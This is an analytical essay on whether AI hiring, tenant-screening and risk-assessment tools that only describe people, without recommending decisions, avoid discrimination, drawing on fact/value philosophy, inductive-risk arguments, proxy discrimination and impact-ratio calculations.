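# Does keeping AI outputs non-evaluative prevent discrimination by the people who use them?

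## What is a non-evaluative output, and why might it prevent discrimination?

Employers, landlords, lenders and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people. Some of these systems recommend an action, such as interviewing an applicant or refusing a loan. Others only provide a description, such as a summary of a record or an estimate of a skill or risk, and a person decides what to do. This kind of description is a non-evaluative output. It gives information about a person without judging whether that information is good or bad, ranking the person or recommending an action.

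The companies that build such systems (the providers) often point to this division of labour when critics accuse them of discrimination. They argue that people discriminate when they make decisions, that whoever receives the description (the user) makes the decision, and that a description alone treats nobody worse than anybody else.

A company with several hundred applicants for a customer service job might use an AI system to read the applications and give the recruiter a short profile of each applicant. The profiles list skills with estimated levels and personality traits such as introversion or conscientiousness, but they don't include a recommendation about whom to interview. Similar products exist. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a case note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a suit by job applicants against Eightfold, a hiring platform that allegedly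 labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any human looks at the application. Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, 2026).

### From recorded fact to automatic decision

The recruiter's system could do less than this, or a good deal more. The table runs from the least directive output to the most.

| Output | What the recruiter would see |
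|---|---|
| Recorded fact | "Call centre, 2019 to 2023", copied from the CV |
| Inferred attribute | "Introvert", a word the applicant never used |
| Trait score | Conscientiousness: 72 out of 100 |
| Flag | "Gap of 14 months in employment" |
| Ranking | 9th of 240 applicants |
| Recommendation | "Invite to interview" |
| Automatic decision | Nothing to decide: the system has already sent the rejection |

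On the usual view, the outputs in this range are non-evaluative up to and including the flag. The philosopher Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates descriptive systems, which supply information, from prescriptive ones, which suggest a course of action. If a medical model classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, for example, the doctor still has to decide whether to remove it, monitor it or leave it alone. Zeiser also counts as descriptive the psychological profiles of job candidates and the risk scores of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. But Zeiser argues that value judgements enter descriptive systems too.

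Whether scores are non-evaluative is disputed. Like a label, a score describes one person, but a recruiter can also sort applicants by score to rank them. For some scores, it is also obvious which end is better. Hardly any employer wants less skill, whereas a recruiter might want high introversion, low introversion or not care. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, sells a tool whose output is even closer to advice. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* describes grades from A to D, where A marks the closest match between an applicant's reported qualifications and the job's requirements. A recruiter with forty As and two hundred Ds can infer which applicants to consider first, even though the grades don't include an explicit recommendation to interview anyone.

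Rule-makers differ on which outputs count as evaluative. New York City (2021) passed a law on automated hiring tools that covers any "score, classification, or recommendation" and leaves out databases and data sets. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules, groups these outputs as "simplified output", along with rankings and tags that assign a trait or skill to a candidate. Software that only transcribes an interview or converts a CV is not covered. So the city draws the line very early, between recorded facts and inferred attributes. However, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources. The law can therefore cover an "introvert" tag at one company but not the same tag at another.

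A German court asked the EU's highest court whether a credit agency has already made an automated decision when it passes a score to a bank "without further comment or recommendation", as the legal news service JD Supra summarized the question. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU court held that it has if the bank draws strongly on the score.

### The legal and statistical terms

Discrimination law covers certain protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a recruiter reads two equally strong profiles and drops the applicant whose CV mentions a mosque. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it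 to. If the recruiter rejects everyone with a career gap, and the job does not require an unbroken career, the rule may shut out more women than men because more women take time off to raise children. In a letter answering a question about employment tests, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles job discrimination, confirmed that an employer can be liable for such a rule without intending to discriminate (EEOC, 2000).

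A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without being one itself. For example, the year someone left school indicates their age to within a year or two.

Auditors commonly measure disparate impact with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer moves 412 of 797 White applicants forward (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

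The city's rules apply the same ratio to scores. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants, works out what share of each group scores above it, and divides each share by the highest one. In the department's example, an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 64.2% of Hispanic or Latino applicants score above the median compared with 37.5% of White applicants, for a ratio of 0.58. The calculation uses no hiring decisions, so a gap between groups can be present in the output before a recruiter decides anything.

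The gap's effect on applicants depends partly on the threshold, the score above or below which the user acts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, the system scores each for conscientiousness, and two recruiters use the same scores. One interviews everyone who scores 50 or more, which is 80 men and 72 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. The other sets the threshold at 80 and interviews 20 men and 10 women, for a ratio of 0.5.

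Disparate impact has an uncertain future in American law. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on what the law permits, told the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In the office's view, unequal results should create liability only where they support a strong inference that the employer meant to discriminate. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the 0.8 line. The EEOC had not yet issued the rule but projected final action for November 2026. The opinion concerns federal law, while New York City's audits rest on the city's own statute. The ratio still measures how differently a tool or rule treats two groups, whatever happens to the legal doctrine.

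### The argument in four premises

*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2024) makes the most careful academic case that discrimination occurs in the decision. It argues that a prediction model cannot by itself be the reason for unfairness, since a prediction affects nobody until someone uses it. On this account, racial discrimination occurs when judges use COMPAS scores to make decisions, not when COMPAS produces the scores.

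Their notation makes the separation exact. A model *f* turns what the provider knows about a person, *X*, into a prediction, *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*). A rule *d* then turns the prediction into a decision, *D* = *d*(*Ŷ*), and may take other things into account. One common standard of fairness, statistical parity, requires the same chance of a given decision in both groups:

P(*D* = *d* | *A* = 1) = P(*D* = *d* | *A* = 0)

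Here *A* marks membership of a protected group, and *d* is a particular decision, such as "interview". The condition is about the decision *D*, but many researchers write such conditions about the prediction *Ŷ*, which assumes that a given prediction always leads to the same decision. The two recruiters with different thresholds show why that assumption is unsafe. But neither threshold could have produced a gap if men and women had had the same distribution of scores.

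Providers who rely on the assumption need more than this distinction. Their argument has four premises, each of which could be false.

1. The output contains no value judgement. This is false if nobody can produce the output without deciding what matters about a person, or which errors are tolerable.
2. The output carries no group disadvantage. This is false if a user without any prejudice, relying on the output, would disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification.
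3. The user's judgement stays independent of the output: the user learns facts from it but does the weighing alone. This is false if the output moves decisions further than its information warrants, or if users adopt it in place of weighing the case.
4. The user therefore bears the responsibility. This is false if the law, or a sound ethical argument, makes the provider answerable as well for what the user decides.

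One of the first two premises can be true while the other is false. For example, the number of years someone has worked without a break involves almost no value judgement, but it still differs between women and men. The fourth premise follows partly from the others, and Scantamburlo and colleagues accept only a qualified version of it. They hold the user responsible for the decision and its consequences, but they also say that the builder of the model must deliver a meaningful and robust prediction and give the user all the information needed to decide fairly.

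Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows less than people hope. The provider has discriminated against nobody, but the recruiter can still reject every applicant with a foreign-sounding name, because leaving out the advice prevents only the discrimination that the advice would have caused.

### Providers who say that they inform and do not decide

Four job applicants are suing Workday over alleged discrimination by race, age, disability and gender. The company calls the claims false. Workday's *Trust by Design*, which gives the company's position as of January 2026, states that its AI "does not make hiring decisions" and that customers "retain full control". Workday's chief responsible AI officer, Trindel, writes in *AI in Hiring* that "AI provides information; it doesn't hire or reject." But the same article says that hiring teams decide whether and how to use "AI-supported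 recommendations". Workday is denying that its software decides, which is a weaker claim than denying that it evaluates. The word "recommendations" is also disputed in the case. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the employers' law firm Seyfarth, the plaintiff says that the products make recommendations, while Workday says that its customers set the criteria and make the decisions.

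In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson says that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That alone is a poor guarantee against group disadvantage. Scantamburlo and colleagues call leaving out the protected characteristic a somewhat naive idea of fairness, since the remaining features may predict it, as the school-leaving year predicts age. Workday also had an outside firm, Secretariat, calculate impact ratios for the A to D grades in Workday's own hiring, for five job profiles in the New York area over six months. The audit reported no evidence of disparate impact, though Workday warns that results may differ for other employers. I think a provider is right to check the second premise by testing its grades in this way.

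Some tenant-screening companies say they leave evaluation to their customers. In *Who decides whether my application is approved or denied?*, Rent Butter tells rejected applicants, "We don't make recommendations or decide outcomes." The property manager sets the criteria and judges the results. RentGrow also says that it makes no rental decisions and sets no eligibility criteria. Its reports nevertheless show a "result" that reflects whether the applicant's information meets the property's requirements, so a landlord who reads it has little left to interpret.

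In criminal justice, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, including age and prior convictions, to estimate how an arrested person will behave if released before trial. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing a court date, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no "violence flag". APPR's *How the PSA Works*, published by the organisation behind the tool, states that the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion". But each local system must first write a matrix that matches scores to conditions of release. The local authority therefore does much of the weighing in advance, with one policy for everyone, and the judge receives that policy along with the score.

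The developers of general-purpose AI models rely less on the assumption. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, requires a qualified person to review any "High-risk AI Recommendation" before someone acts on it, apart from certain wholly favourable decisions. These recommendations include screening or ranking job candidates and producing a credit score for a lending decision, but not internal summaries and analysis, unless those are the final recommendation. A ranking of applicants therefore needs review where a summary of one may not, although the policy's ban on discriminatory practices covers both. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also require human review before high-stakes automated actions in employment and housing, but they separately forbid the "evaluation or classification of individuals" by their social behaviour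 or personal traits. Read literally, that would rule out the recruiter's personality profiles even if no advice followed.

### What speaks for stopping at description

The assumption is attractive, probably most of all because it respects the user's authority. Zeiser imagines a recruiter, Susan, who wants a balanced and diverse workforce, sometimes puts team spirit or a specialist skill first, likes a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. These preferences make the decision hers. If she follows a tool that ranks candidates by weights she has never seen, the choice reflects values she has not endorsed, and she will struggle to defend it to a disappointed applicant. A tool that only reports skills leaves more of the weighing to her.

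The same fact can also matter differently to different users. An applicant's introversion may matter to a call centre but be irrelevant, or welcome, in an archive. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose decision on a loan depends on the interest rate and its business strategy as well as the chance of repayment. A provider with hundreds of customers cannot know all their aims, and a single built-in recommendation would suit some of them badly.

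Non-evaluative outputs might also make people less likely to defer to the system. A busy recruiter who sees "reject" may not bother to overrule it. If the output is "introvert, advanced spreadsheets", the recruiter has no verdict to approve and must form one. Zeiser draws a similar contrast between a person who hands the whole verdict to the system and one who uses its output as evidence for a belief, then decides what to do. The prediction that people will defer less is plausible, but a recruiter can also read a description as a verdict.

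A clear division of labour can also help the people being assessed. Rent Butter tells applicants to take errors in the data to the company and questions about a refusal to the property manager, so each complaint goes to someone who can deal with it. The drawback is that Rent Butter, by its own account, cannot see how managers weigh the results. If a manager used its reports to keep out families of a particular religion, the company would have no obvious way of finding out.

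## Can a description of a person be free of value judgements?

The first premise of the providers' argument, that the output contains no value judgement, draws on an old idea. In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Later philosophers turned this remark into the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

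Suppose an applicant has had three jobs in two years. To conclude that she should be rejected, a recruiter needs another premise, such as "we shouldn't hire people who change jobs often", and that premise is a value judgement. Two recruiters can agree on every fact in the CV and both reason correctly, yet decide differently because their values differ. Providers are at least right that a decision needs a value judgement, which facts alone cannot supply.

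But Hume's rule only covers inferring one statement from another. It doesn't settle whether a given statement is purely an "is" statement, or what its author had to decide before making it. It also doesn't guarantee that the user is the first to introduce a value. If a screening company knows that landlords dislike late payers, it can build its whole report around late payments. The company has then already acted on the value that the landlord is supposed to add.

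In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Putnam (2002) accepts that separating facts from values can be useful, but denies that every statement must be one or the other. Putnam argues that the sharp version of the distinction depended on a very narrow idea of a fact. For Hume, a fact was roughly something that people can have a sense impression of. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted all meaningful language to resemble the language of physics, allowed simple observable properties such as "blue" and "hot", and theoretical terms such as "electron" that help to predict observations. Words for character fit badly into either group. People don't see introversion as they see blue, so counting "introvert" as a fact requires a broader idea of facts than the one used to exclude values.

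### Words that describe and appraise at once

"Lazy", "aggressive" and "conscientious" are especially hard to classify as either descriptions or value judgements. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick". Whether they apply depends on the facts. For example, a man who has never shrunk from danger is not a coward. But applying them also gives people a reason to act, or to approve or disapprove. "Good" and "ought" are thin by comparison, because they express a judgement but describe very little.

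Putnam's main example is "cruel". Someone who tells a parent that their child's teacher is very cruel has criticized the teacher without needing to add that the teacher is bad. But a historian can use the word just to explain why a king's subjects rebelled.

Philosophers who want to keep facts and values apart have answered that words like "rude" are plain descriptions. R. M. Hare told of a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting at him. When the teacher called the blow rude, the boy agreed with a grin, and Hare concluded that he had accepted the description without the criticism. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought that rudeness is bad and that the spitter deserved it. If rudeness didn't normally count against an act, there would be no reason to say that it is sometimes right, just as there is no reason to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

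Another answer splits a word like "cruel" into a neutral description, "causes deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam objects that the neutral description picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from using their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. To sort such cases correctly, a speaker has to see them, at least in imagination, as someone who cares about cruelty would.

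"Lazy" is also hard to split into a neutral description and a value judgement. The neutral part can't be low output, because a man recovering from surgery produces little and isn't lazy. It can't be short hours either, since that would make every part-time worker lazy. Calling someone lazy implies that they could and should have done more, and a record of hours doesn't show whether they should have.

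Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), defends a third position, that speakers usually convey an appraisal by using a word like "lewd", but the appraisal isn't part of the word's meaning. Some of the evidence is that people who see nothing wrong with open sexuality hesitate to call a show lewd, but also hesitate to say it isn't, because either way they seem to accept that lewdness is a fault. If the word's meaning simply added "and that's bad" to a description of the show, denying that the show is lewd shouldn't still convey disapproval of lewdness. Opponents can reply that some words have presuppositions as part of their meaning, and that these survive denial too.

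If Väyrynen is right, a provider could use "lazy" only for its descriptive meaning and tell its customers so. The recruiter would probably still take the word as a criticism, because people ordinarily use it that way, and a disclaimer in the product documentation would do little to prevent this.

Thick words can still be accurate. According to Putnam, Williams accepted that "Peter is cruel" can be true in the same sense as "Grass is green". So a provider cannot defend the first premise by showing that its labels are correct, because a correct label such as "lazy" can still be a criticism of an applicant.

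### From trait names to trait scores

Psychologists can avoid the problem of defining these words by using trait scores. To define conscientiousness, for example, they can ask people to rate how well a set of statements fits them, then add up the ratings and put the total on a scale. A score of 72 is then a summary of someone's answers, compared with other people's or with the possible maximum. This is close to what Carnap wanted from a theoretical term, and it removes much of the value judgement.

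Keeping value judgements out of a description works best when the recruiter never sees the trait's name. "Conscientiousness: 72" reads as praise, while "Scale C: 72" hardly does. Neuroticism has the opposite slant, since few applicants would want a high score for it. Some tests reverse that scale and call it emotional stability, so the same answers that would have given a high score on an undesirable trait give a low score on a desirable one.

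Personality test questions can also mix description with evaluation. The International Personality Item Pool, a free collection of test items that many researchers use, includes the statement "I shirk my duties", and anyone who agrees with it has judged themselves. An AI system that infers traits from a cover letter may not use a questionnaire. If it learns from supervisors' ratings of past employees, "conscientious" in its output means roughly "like the people those supervisors called conscientious", whatever standards they used.

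Trait words differ in how much judgement they carry. "Aggressive" is a compliment in some sales teams and a warning in a care home, while "introvert" carries only a slight judgement in most offices. Flags can also carry a judgement without describing anyone's character. Calling fourteen months between jobs a "gap" assumes that employment should be continuous, while "left in March 2022, started in May 2023" gives the same information without that assumption.

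### Choosing what to include

A provider that removes every thick word still has to decide which facts to report. Sen (1980), in *Description as Choice*, argued that describing something always involves selection, because there are far more true statements about it than anyone could use. Sen made such a selection when he wrote about India. According to *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023), he deliberately emphasised the country's traditions of argument and reasoning, partly because others had neglected them and partly because they support democracy and secularism. He did not present this as the only relevant picture, but the article criticises him for sometimes going further and writing as if the emperors Ashoka and Akbar had been typical of Indian rulers.

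A report on a tenant can mislead in the same way even if every line is true. If a company collects eviction filings but not outcomes, its report will show that a landlord filed for eviction in 2023 but not that the court dismissed the case, which is the fact the tenant would most want a new landlord to see.

Including everything does not solve the problem, because a recruiter with 240 applications will read only a few lines of each profile. Copying what the applicant wrote is better, because the applicant then makes most of the choices about what to include. It also fits Sen's later work on identity. According to *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist*, Sen holds that people belong to many groups at once and should be able to categorise themselves instead of having others pigeonhole them. The employer's form still limits what applicants can say, because it has questions about some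 things and no room for others.

However, the fact that descriptions are selective is a weak objection to the first premise on its own. Sen later warned against treating the interest behind a description as mainly ethical or prescriptive. An employer who asks warehouse applicants about forklift licences has decided what is relevant to the job but hasn't judged anybody. The choice of what to include becomes more contentious when a fact is relevant only on a disputed view of what makes a good employee or tenant, as with the 14 months between jobs.

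### How much evidence is enough?

Even a neutral, relevant statement can be wrong, and someone has to decide how sure to be before making it. Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) made the classic four-step argument that deciding how sure to be brings values into science itself.

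1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Wavell, who credits Rudner's article with rekindling the controversy over values in science, quotes two examples from it. People should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they need less evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

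A provider that flags CVs for a "possible false degree" compares each one with university records, which are incomplete, and must decide how poor a match should trigger the flag. If 20 of 1,000 applicants have invented a degree, a sensitive rule might flag 18 of them along with 98 honest applicants, while a cautious rule might flag 12 of them and 10 honest applicants. The sensitive rule catches six more invented degrees but wrongly flags 88 more people. The provider can't tell from the university records whether that trade-off is worth it, and the recruiter who sees the flag may not know that anyone had to choose.

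The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. She studied experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Scientists therefore make a value judgement when they classify the slides, before they decide whether to accept a hypothesis.

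Douglas also distinguished two ways in which values can influence a conclusion. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason to accept a claim, as when a provider labels applicants "reliable" because it wants more of them to get jobs. In an indirect role, a value only affects how much evidence the provider requires, as when it requires more before writing "aggressive" because the word could keep an applicant from getting a job. Values in a direct role distort a description, but their indirect role is hard to avoid, and a careful provider will use them that way deliberately.

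The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that Rudner had failed to distinguish deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and that only the second depends on ethical values. A scientist may be able to form a belief without considering what others will do with it. It is harder for a company that sells flags to recruiters to claim this, since it produces them for people who are about to act.

### Four choices behind a risk score

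Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the argument to software that predicts reoffending. Building such software requires people to make trade-offs that reflect their values, so Biddle considers the software value-laden in much the same way as a human decision. Zeiser relies on Rudner, Douglas and Biddle to argue that descriptive decision support is not neutral.

Developers first have to choose which outcome to predict. They want to predict crime, but they have records of arrests and convictions. Arrest records include some innocent people, and conviction records leave out some guilty ones. (A hospital faces a similar choice if it uses the cost of past care to measure who needs care.) Developers must also decide whether driving on a suspended licence should count the same as robbery, and whether to follow people for two years or five. These choices change who counts as a reoffender.

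Records from a heavily policed district contain more arrests for the same behaviour, and old records reflect old laws. Zeiser reports that Biddle doubts such data can be organised in a value-neutral way, since even developers who try to correct for past injustice have to decide what counted as injustice and how to measure it. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, an article Biddle builds on, Eaglin finds that designing recidivism risk tools requires normative judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, which developers make without legal guidance.

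The remaining two choices, the acceptable error rates and the cutoff between "medium" and "high", are closely linked. COMPAS, for instance, scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. If the company counted 7 as high, many defendants would move from medium to high risk, although nobody had learned anything new about them.

Some simple algebra shows what such a cut implies. Suppose a judge detains everyone with the label "high" and releases everyone else. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant would be arrested again if released, *a* the harm of detaining someone who would not have been, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who is. Detention has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a* and release one of *pb*, so detention does less harm only if

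*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If detaining a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are equally bad, "high" should start at 50%. Someone who thinks the wrongful detention is ten times worse would start it at 91%. A provider that starts it at 30% has in effect decided, for this judge, that a wrongful release is about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful detention. The judge may disagree, but can't tell from the word "high" that the provider has made this choice.

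### Reporting only the probability

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best reply to Rudner in 1956. He rejected the first step of Rudner's argument, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should instead work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey. No single verdict of "safe" suits both, but both can use the probability.

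A provider with hundreds of customers is in much the same position as Jeffrey's scientist. It could drop the labels "medium" and "high" and report only the number.

Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.31 must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.31, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's own confidence. With software, Rudner's objection applies to the people who release it. Calculating a number doesn't require the model to accept a hypothesis, but somebody has to decide that the model is accurate enough to sell.

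Suppose, then, that a model gives a defendant a 0.31 probability of arrest within two years, with no label. Opinions about which mistakes are worse need not have affected that number at all. Developers often train a model by penalising the squared difference between its output *q* and what actually happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. If a share *p* of the people with certain features are later arrested, the average penalty for giving them all the score *q* is

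*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the best possible output is the actual arrest rate, whatever the developers think about prison. A model that achieves this is calibrated. For example, 31% of the people it scores at 0.31 are arrested.

Developers can also put their opinions into the number. If they penalise missed arrests five times as heavily, the best output for people with a true arrest rate of *p* becomes 5*p* / (5*p* + 1 − *p*), so people with a true rate of 20% receive a score of 0.56. A judge who read that as a probability would think them more likely than not to be arrested. Anyone who has the outcomes can catch this by comparing them with the scores, which is a good reason to prefer numbers to labels.

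Jeffrey's reply therefore deals with the fourth of Biddle's choices and, for a calibrated model, most of the third. It doesn't address the first two, since the number is still a probability of *arrest*, estimated from particular records. Some scores also aren't probabilities. A COMPAS score of 8 places a defendant in the eighth tenth of a comparison group, so a defendant with the same record could get a different score if the comparison group changed. The developers also chose to report the chance of the bad outcome, when they could have reported the same defendant's 69% chance of not being arrested.

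American weather forecasts involve similar decisions. A 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance of at least a hundredth of an inch, a threshold somebody had to choose. Hardly anyone objects, because little depends on it and people broadly agree about what rain is. There is much less agreement about what should count as reoffending, and a defendant's freedom may depend on the answer.

### Which outputs come close

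If every choice of what to measure counts as a value judgement, no output is free of them. Putnam also counts the preference for simple, coherent theories as a value, so a developer who keeps a model small for simplicity has made a value judgement. In that sense the first premise is false even for weather forecasts, which makes the point too broad to be much use against providers. They can still make the narrower claim that the output does not appraise the person or settle which mistakes about them are tolerable.

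Facts copied from a record, such as the dates of someone's last job, come closest to being free of value judgements, especially if the applicant supplied them and the user chose the questions. A calibrated probability of a clearly defined event comes next, provided that the user can see what the event is and which records the estimate came from. "A 12% chance of missing a court date" is better in this respect than "a 12% risk of failure". A questionnaire score under a neutral name is also reasonably close.

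Flags are further from being free of value judgements, because the provider has decided that a feature deserves attention and how much evidence is enough to report it. "High risk" is not value-free, since it depends on a judgement about errors, and the user can't see that judgement. "Lazy" and "culture fit" aren't value-free either, and better data would not help, because there is no neutral fact to measure.

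Ranking outputs by how much of the provider's judgement they contain gives a different order from ranking them by how far they direct the user, which runs from recorded facts to automatic decisions. The label "aggressive" contains much more of the provider's judgement than a probability of 0.31. But the label leaves a recruiter free to do anything, while the probability can decide a case outright if a local rule ties the decision to it.

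## How can an accurate description carry discrimination with it?

A person's height in centimetres is about as free of value judgements as a description can be. But men are taller than women on average, so a warehouse that accepts only applicants taller than 180 cm will turn away nearly all women, whether or not the manager is prejudiced. Whether the rule is unlawful depends on whether the job requires tall people, but in either case accurate measurements lead to unequal outcomes for men and women.

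The providers' second premise is that the output doesn't disadvantage any group, but an accurate output still can. Everyone knows that height is linked to sex, but when an AI system builds one score from hundreds of features, the provider and the recruiter may both fail to notice that the score partly measures a protected characteristic.

### How a missing characteristic comes back

Providers usually keep protected characteristics out of the data. Suppose a provider wants to estimate whether an applicant will stay in a job for two years. In the employer's records, 80% of men and 60% of women stayed that long, perhaps because the company made life difficult for parents. The provider deletes the column for sex and trains a model on everything else in the old applications, including hobbies.

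The records cover 500 men and 500 women, of whom 10 men and 90 women mentioned playing netball. Netball has no effect on how long anybody stays, but 62% of the people who mentioned it stayed (8 men and 54 women), compared with 71% of everyone else. A model trained to predict staying will therefore give a lower estimate to anyone who mentions netball, including the 10 men.

One hobby moves the estimate by only nine percentage points. If the model can also use first names, schools, sports and periods of part-time work, together they may indicate sex almost with certainty. The estimates then approach 60% for women and 80% for men, the figures the model would have produced if the provider had kept the column.

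*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it does so. Using netball to predict who will stay fits this definition, since netball helps the prediction only by separating women from men. Putting sex back into the model would confirm this. Netball would then add nothing to the prediction, because 60% of women stay whether they play or not.

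Many features correlate with a protected characteristic without being a proxy for it. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to get tested for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of cancer, so it serves as a proxy for genetic risk. It probably isn't a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included each customer's race. Black customers may still pay more on average, which can be disparate impact without being proxy discrimination by race.

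Some people use a proxy on purpose. After American laws banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. This is disparate treatment, because the firm chooses the neighbourhood for its racial make-up. The US Supreme Court considered such a motive in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), about a man whose employer fired him shortly before his pension vested. The court held that years of service are not the same as age, though the two correlate. The case would have been different if the company had targeted people by pension status because they were likely to be old.

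The netball model can lead to discrimination without any such motive, since the provider wanted an accurate estimate and the recruiter wants people who stay. Prince and Schwarcz consider this kind of proxy discrimination almost inevitable when a protected characteristic predicts the outcome in a way that other available data can't capture more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest case, since it causes the illness that an insurer wants to predict. Car insurance is a less clear case. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little direct information about how carefully someone drives. If they start recording how often a driver brakes suddenly, sex may no longer help them predict accidents. If sex predicts job performance only because the job requires height, the employer can ask applicants how tall they are.

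A provider can therefore sometimes reduce proxy discrimination by collecting more information about people, so the least informative description is not always the safest. The claim that proxy discrimination is "almost inevitable" also assumes that the data contain good proxies. A model given only a typing test result and a forklift licence has little information from which to infer anyone's sex. Prince and Schwarcz admit that with large data sets it is very hard to tell in advance which kind of link a model will use, and several can operate at once.

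The recruiter sees "Chance of staying two years: 62%". This output contains no ranking or advice and doesn't mention sex. It is also correct, in that 62% of people with this feature did stay.

### One score, several thresholds

Even when a score uses no proxies, a small difference between groups can have large effects. Suppose a system scores two equally large groups of applicants for some trait. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the group averages differ by a modest 0.3. If a recruiter picked one applicant at random from each group, the one from the lower-scoring group would have the higher score 42% of the time.

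Put the overall average at zero, so that the group averages are 0.15 and −0.15. The share of a group with average *m* that scores above a threshold *t* is

1 − Φ(*t* − *m*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A recruiter who wants the top half of all applicants sets *t* at 0, one who wants the top fifth sets it at 0.85, and one who wants the top twentieth sets it at 1.66.

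| Applicants the user selects | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 95% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 0.97 |
| Top 50% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| Top 20% | 24% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Top 5% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 0.54 |

With 1,000 people in each group, the most selective recruiter takes 65 from the higher-scoring group and 35 from the lower-scoring one. The ratio of lower-scoring to higher-scoring group members falls as recruiters become more selective, because the number of people at each score drops faster in the lower-scoring group. At *t* standard deviations above the overall average, there are e^(−0.3*t*) people from the lower-scoring group for each person from the higher-scoring one. The numbers are equal at the average, but at two standard deviations above it there are only 55 people from the lower-scoring group for every 100 from the higher-scoring one.

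The description is the same in every row. The user's threshold determines the size of the disparity, and a user who screens out only the bottom 5% causes hardly any. But as long as users apply one threshold to everybody (a biased user might not), every threshold in this example favours the same group. If a user prefers low scores instead, as an archive might for extraversion, the disadvantage moves to the other group and can be just as large. The provider can therefore know that selecting people by this score will disadvantage one group, even if it doesn't know which.

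The example also shows a weakness in auditing scores at the median, as New York City's rules do. With a gap of 0.27, the ratio at the median would be 0.81, just above the usual warning line. But if an employer used the same scores to select the top 5%, the ratio would be 0.57.

### Is the difference real?

The gap of 0.3 could mean that the groups differ in the trait, or that the score measures one group badly. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias, where the data don't match the world, from societal bias, where the data match an unjust world. In their example of measurement error, some records of past repayment cover only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, done more of their borrowing informally, so these records leave out loans their members repaid.

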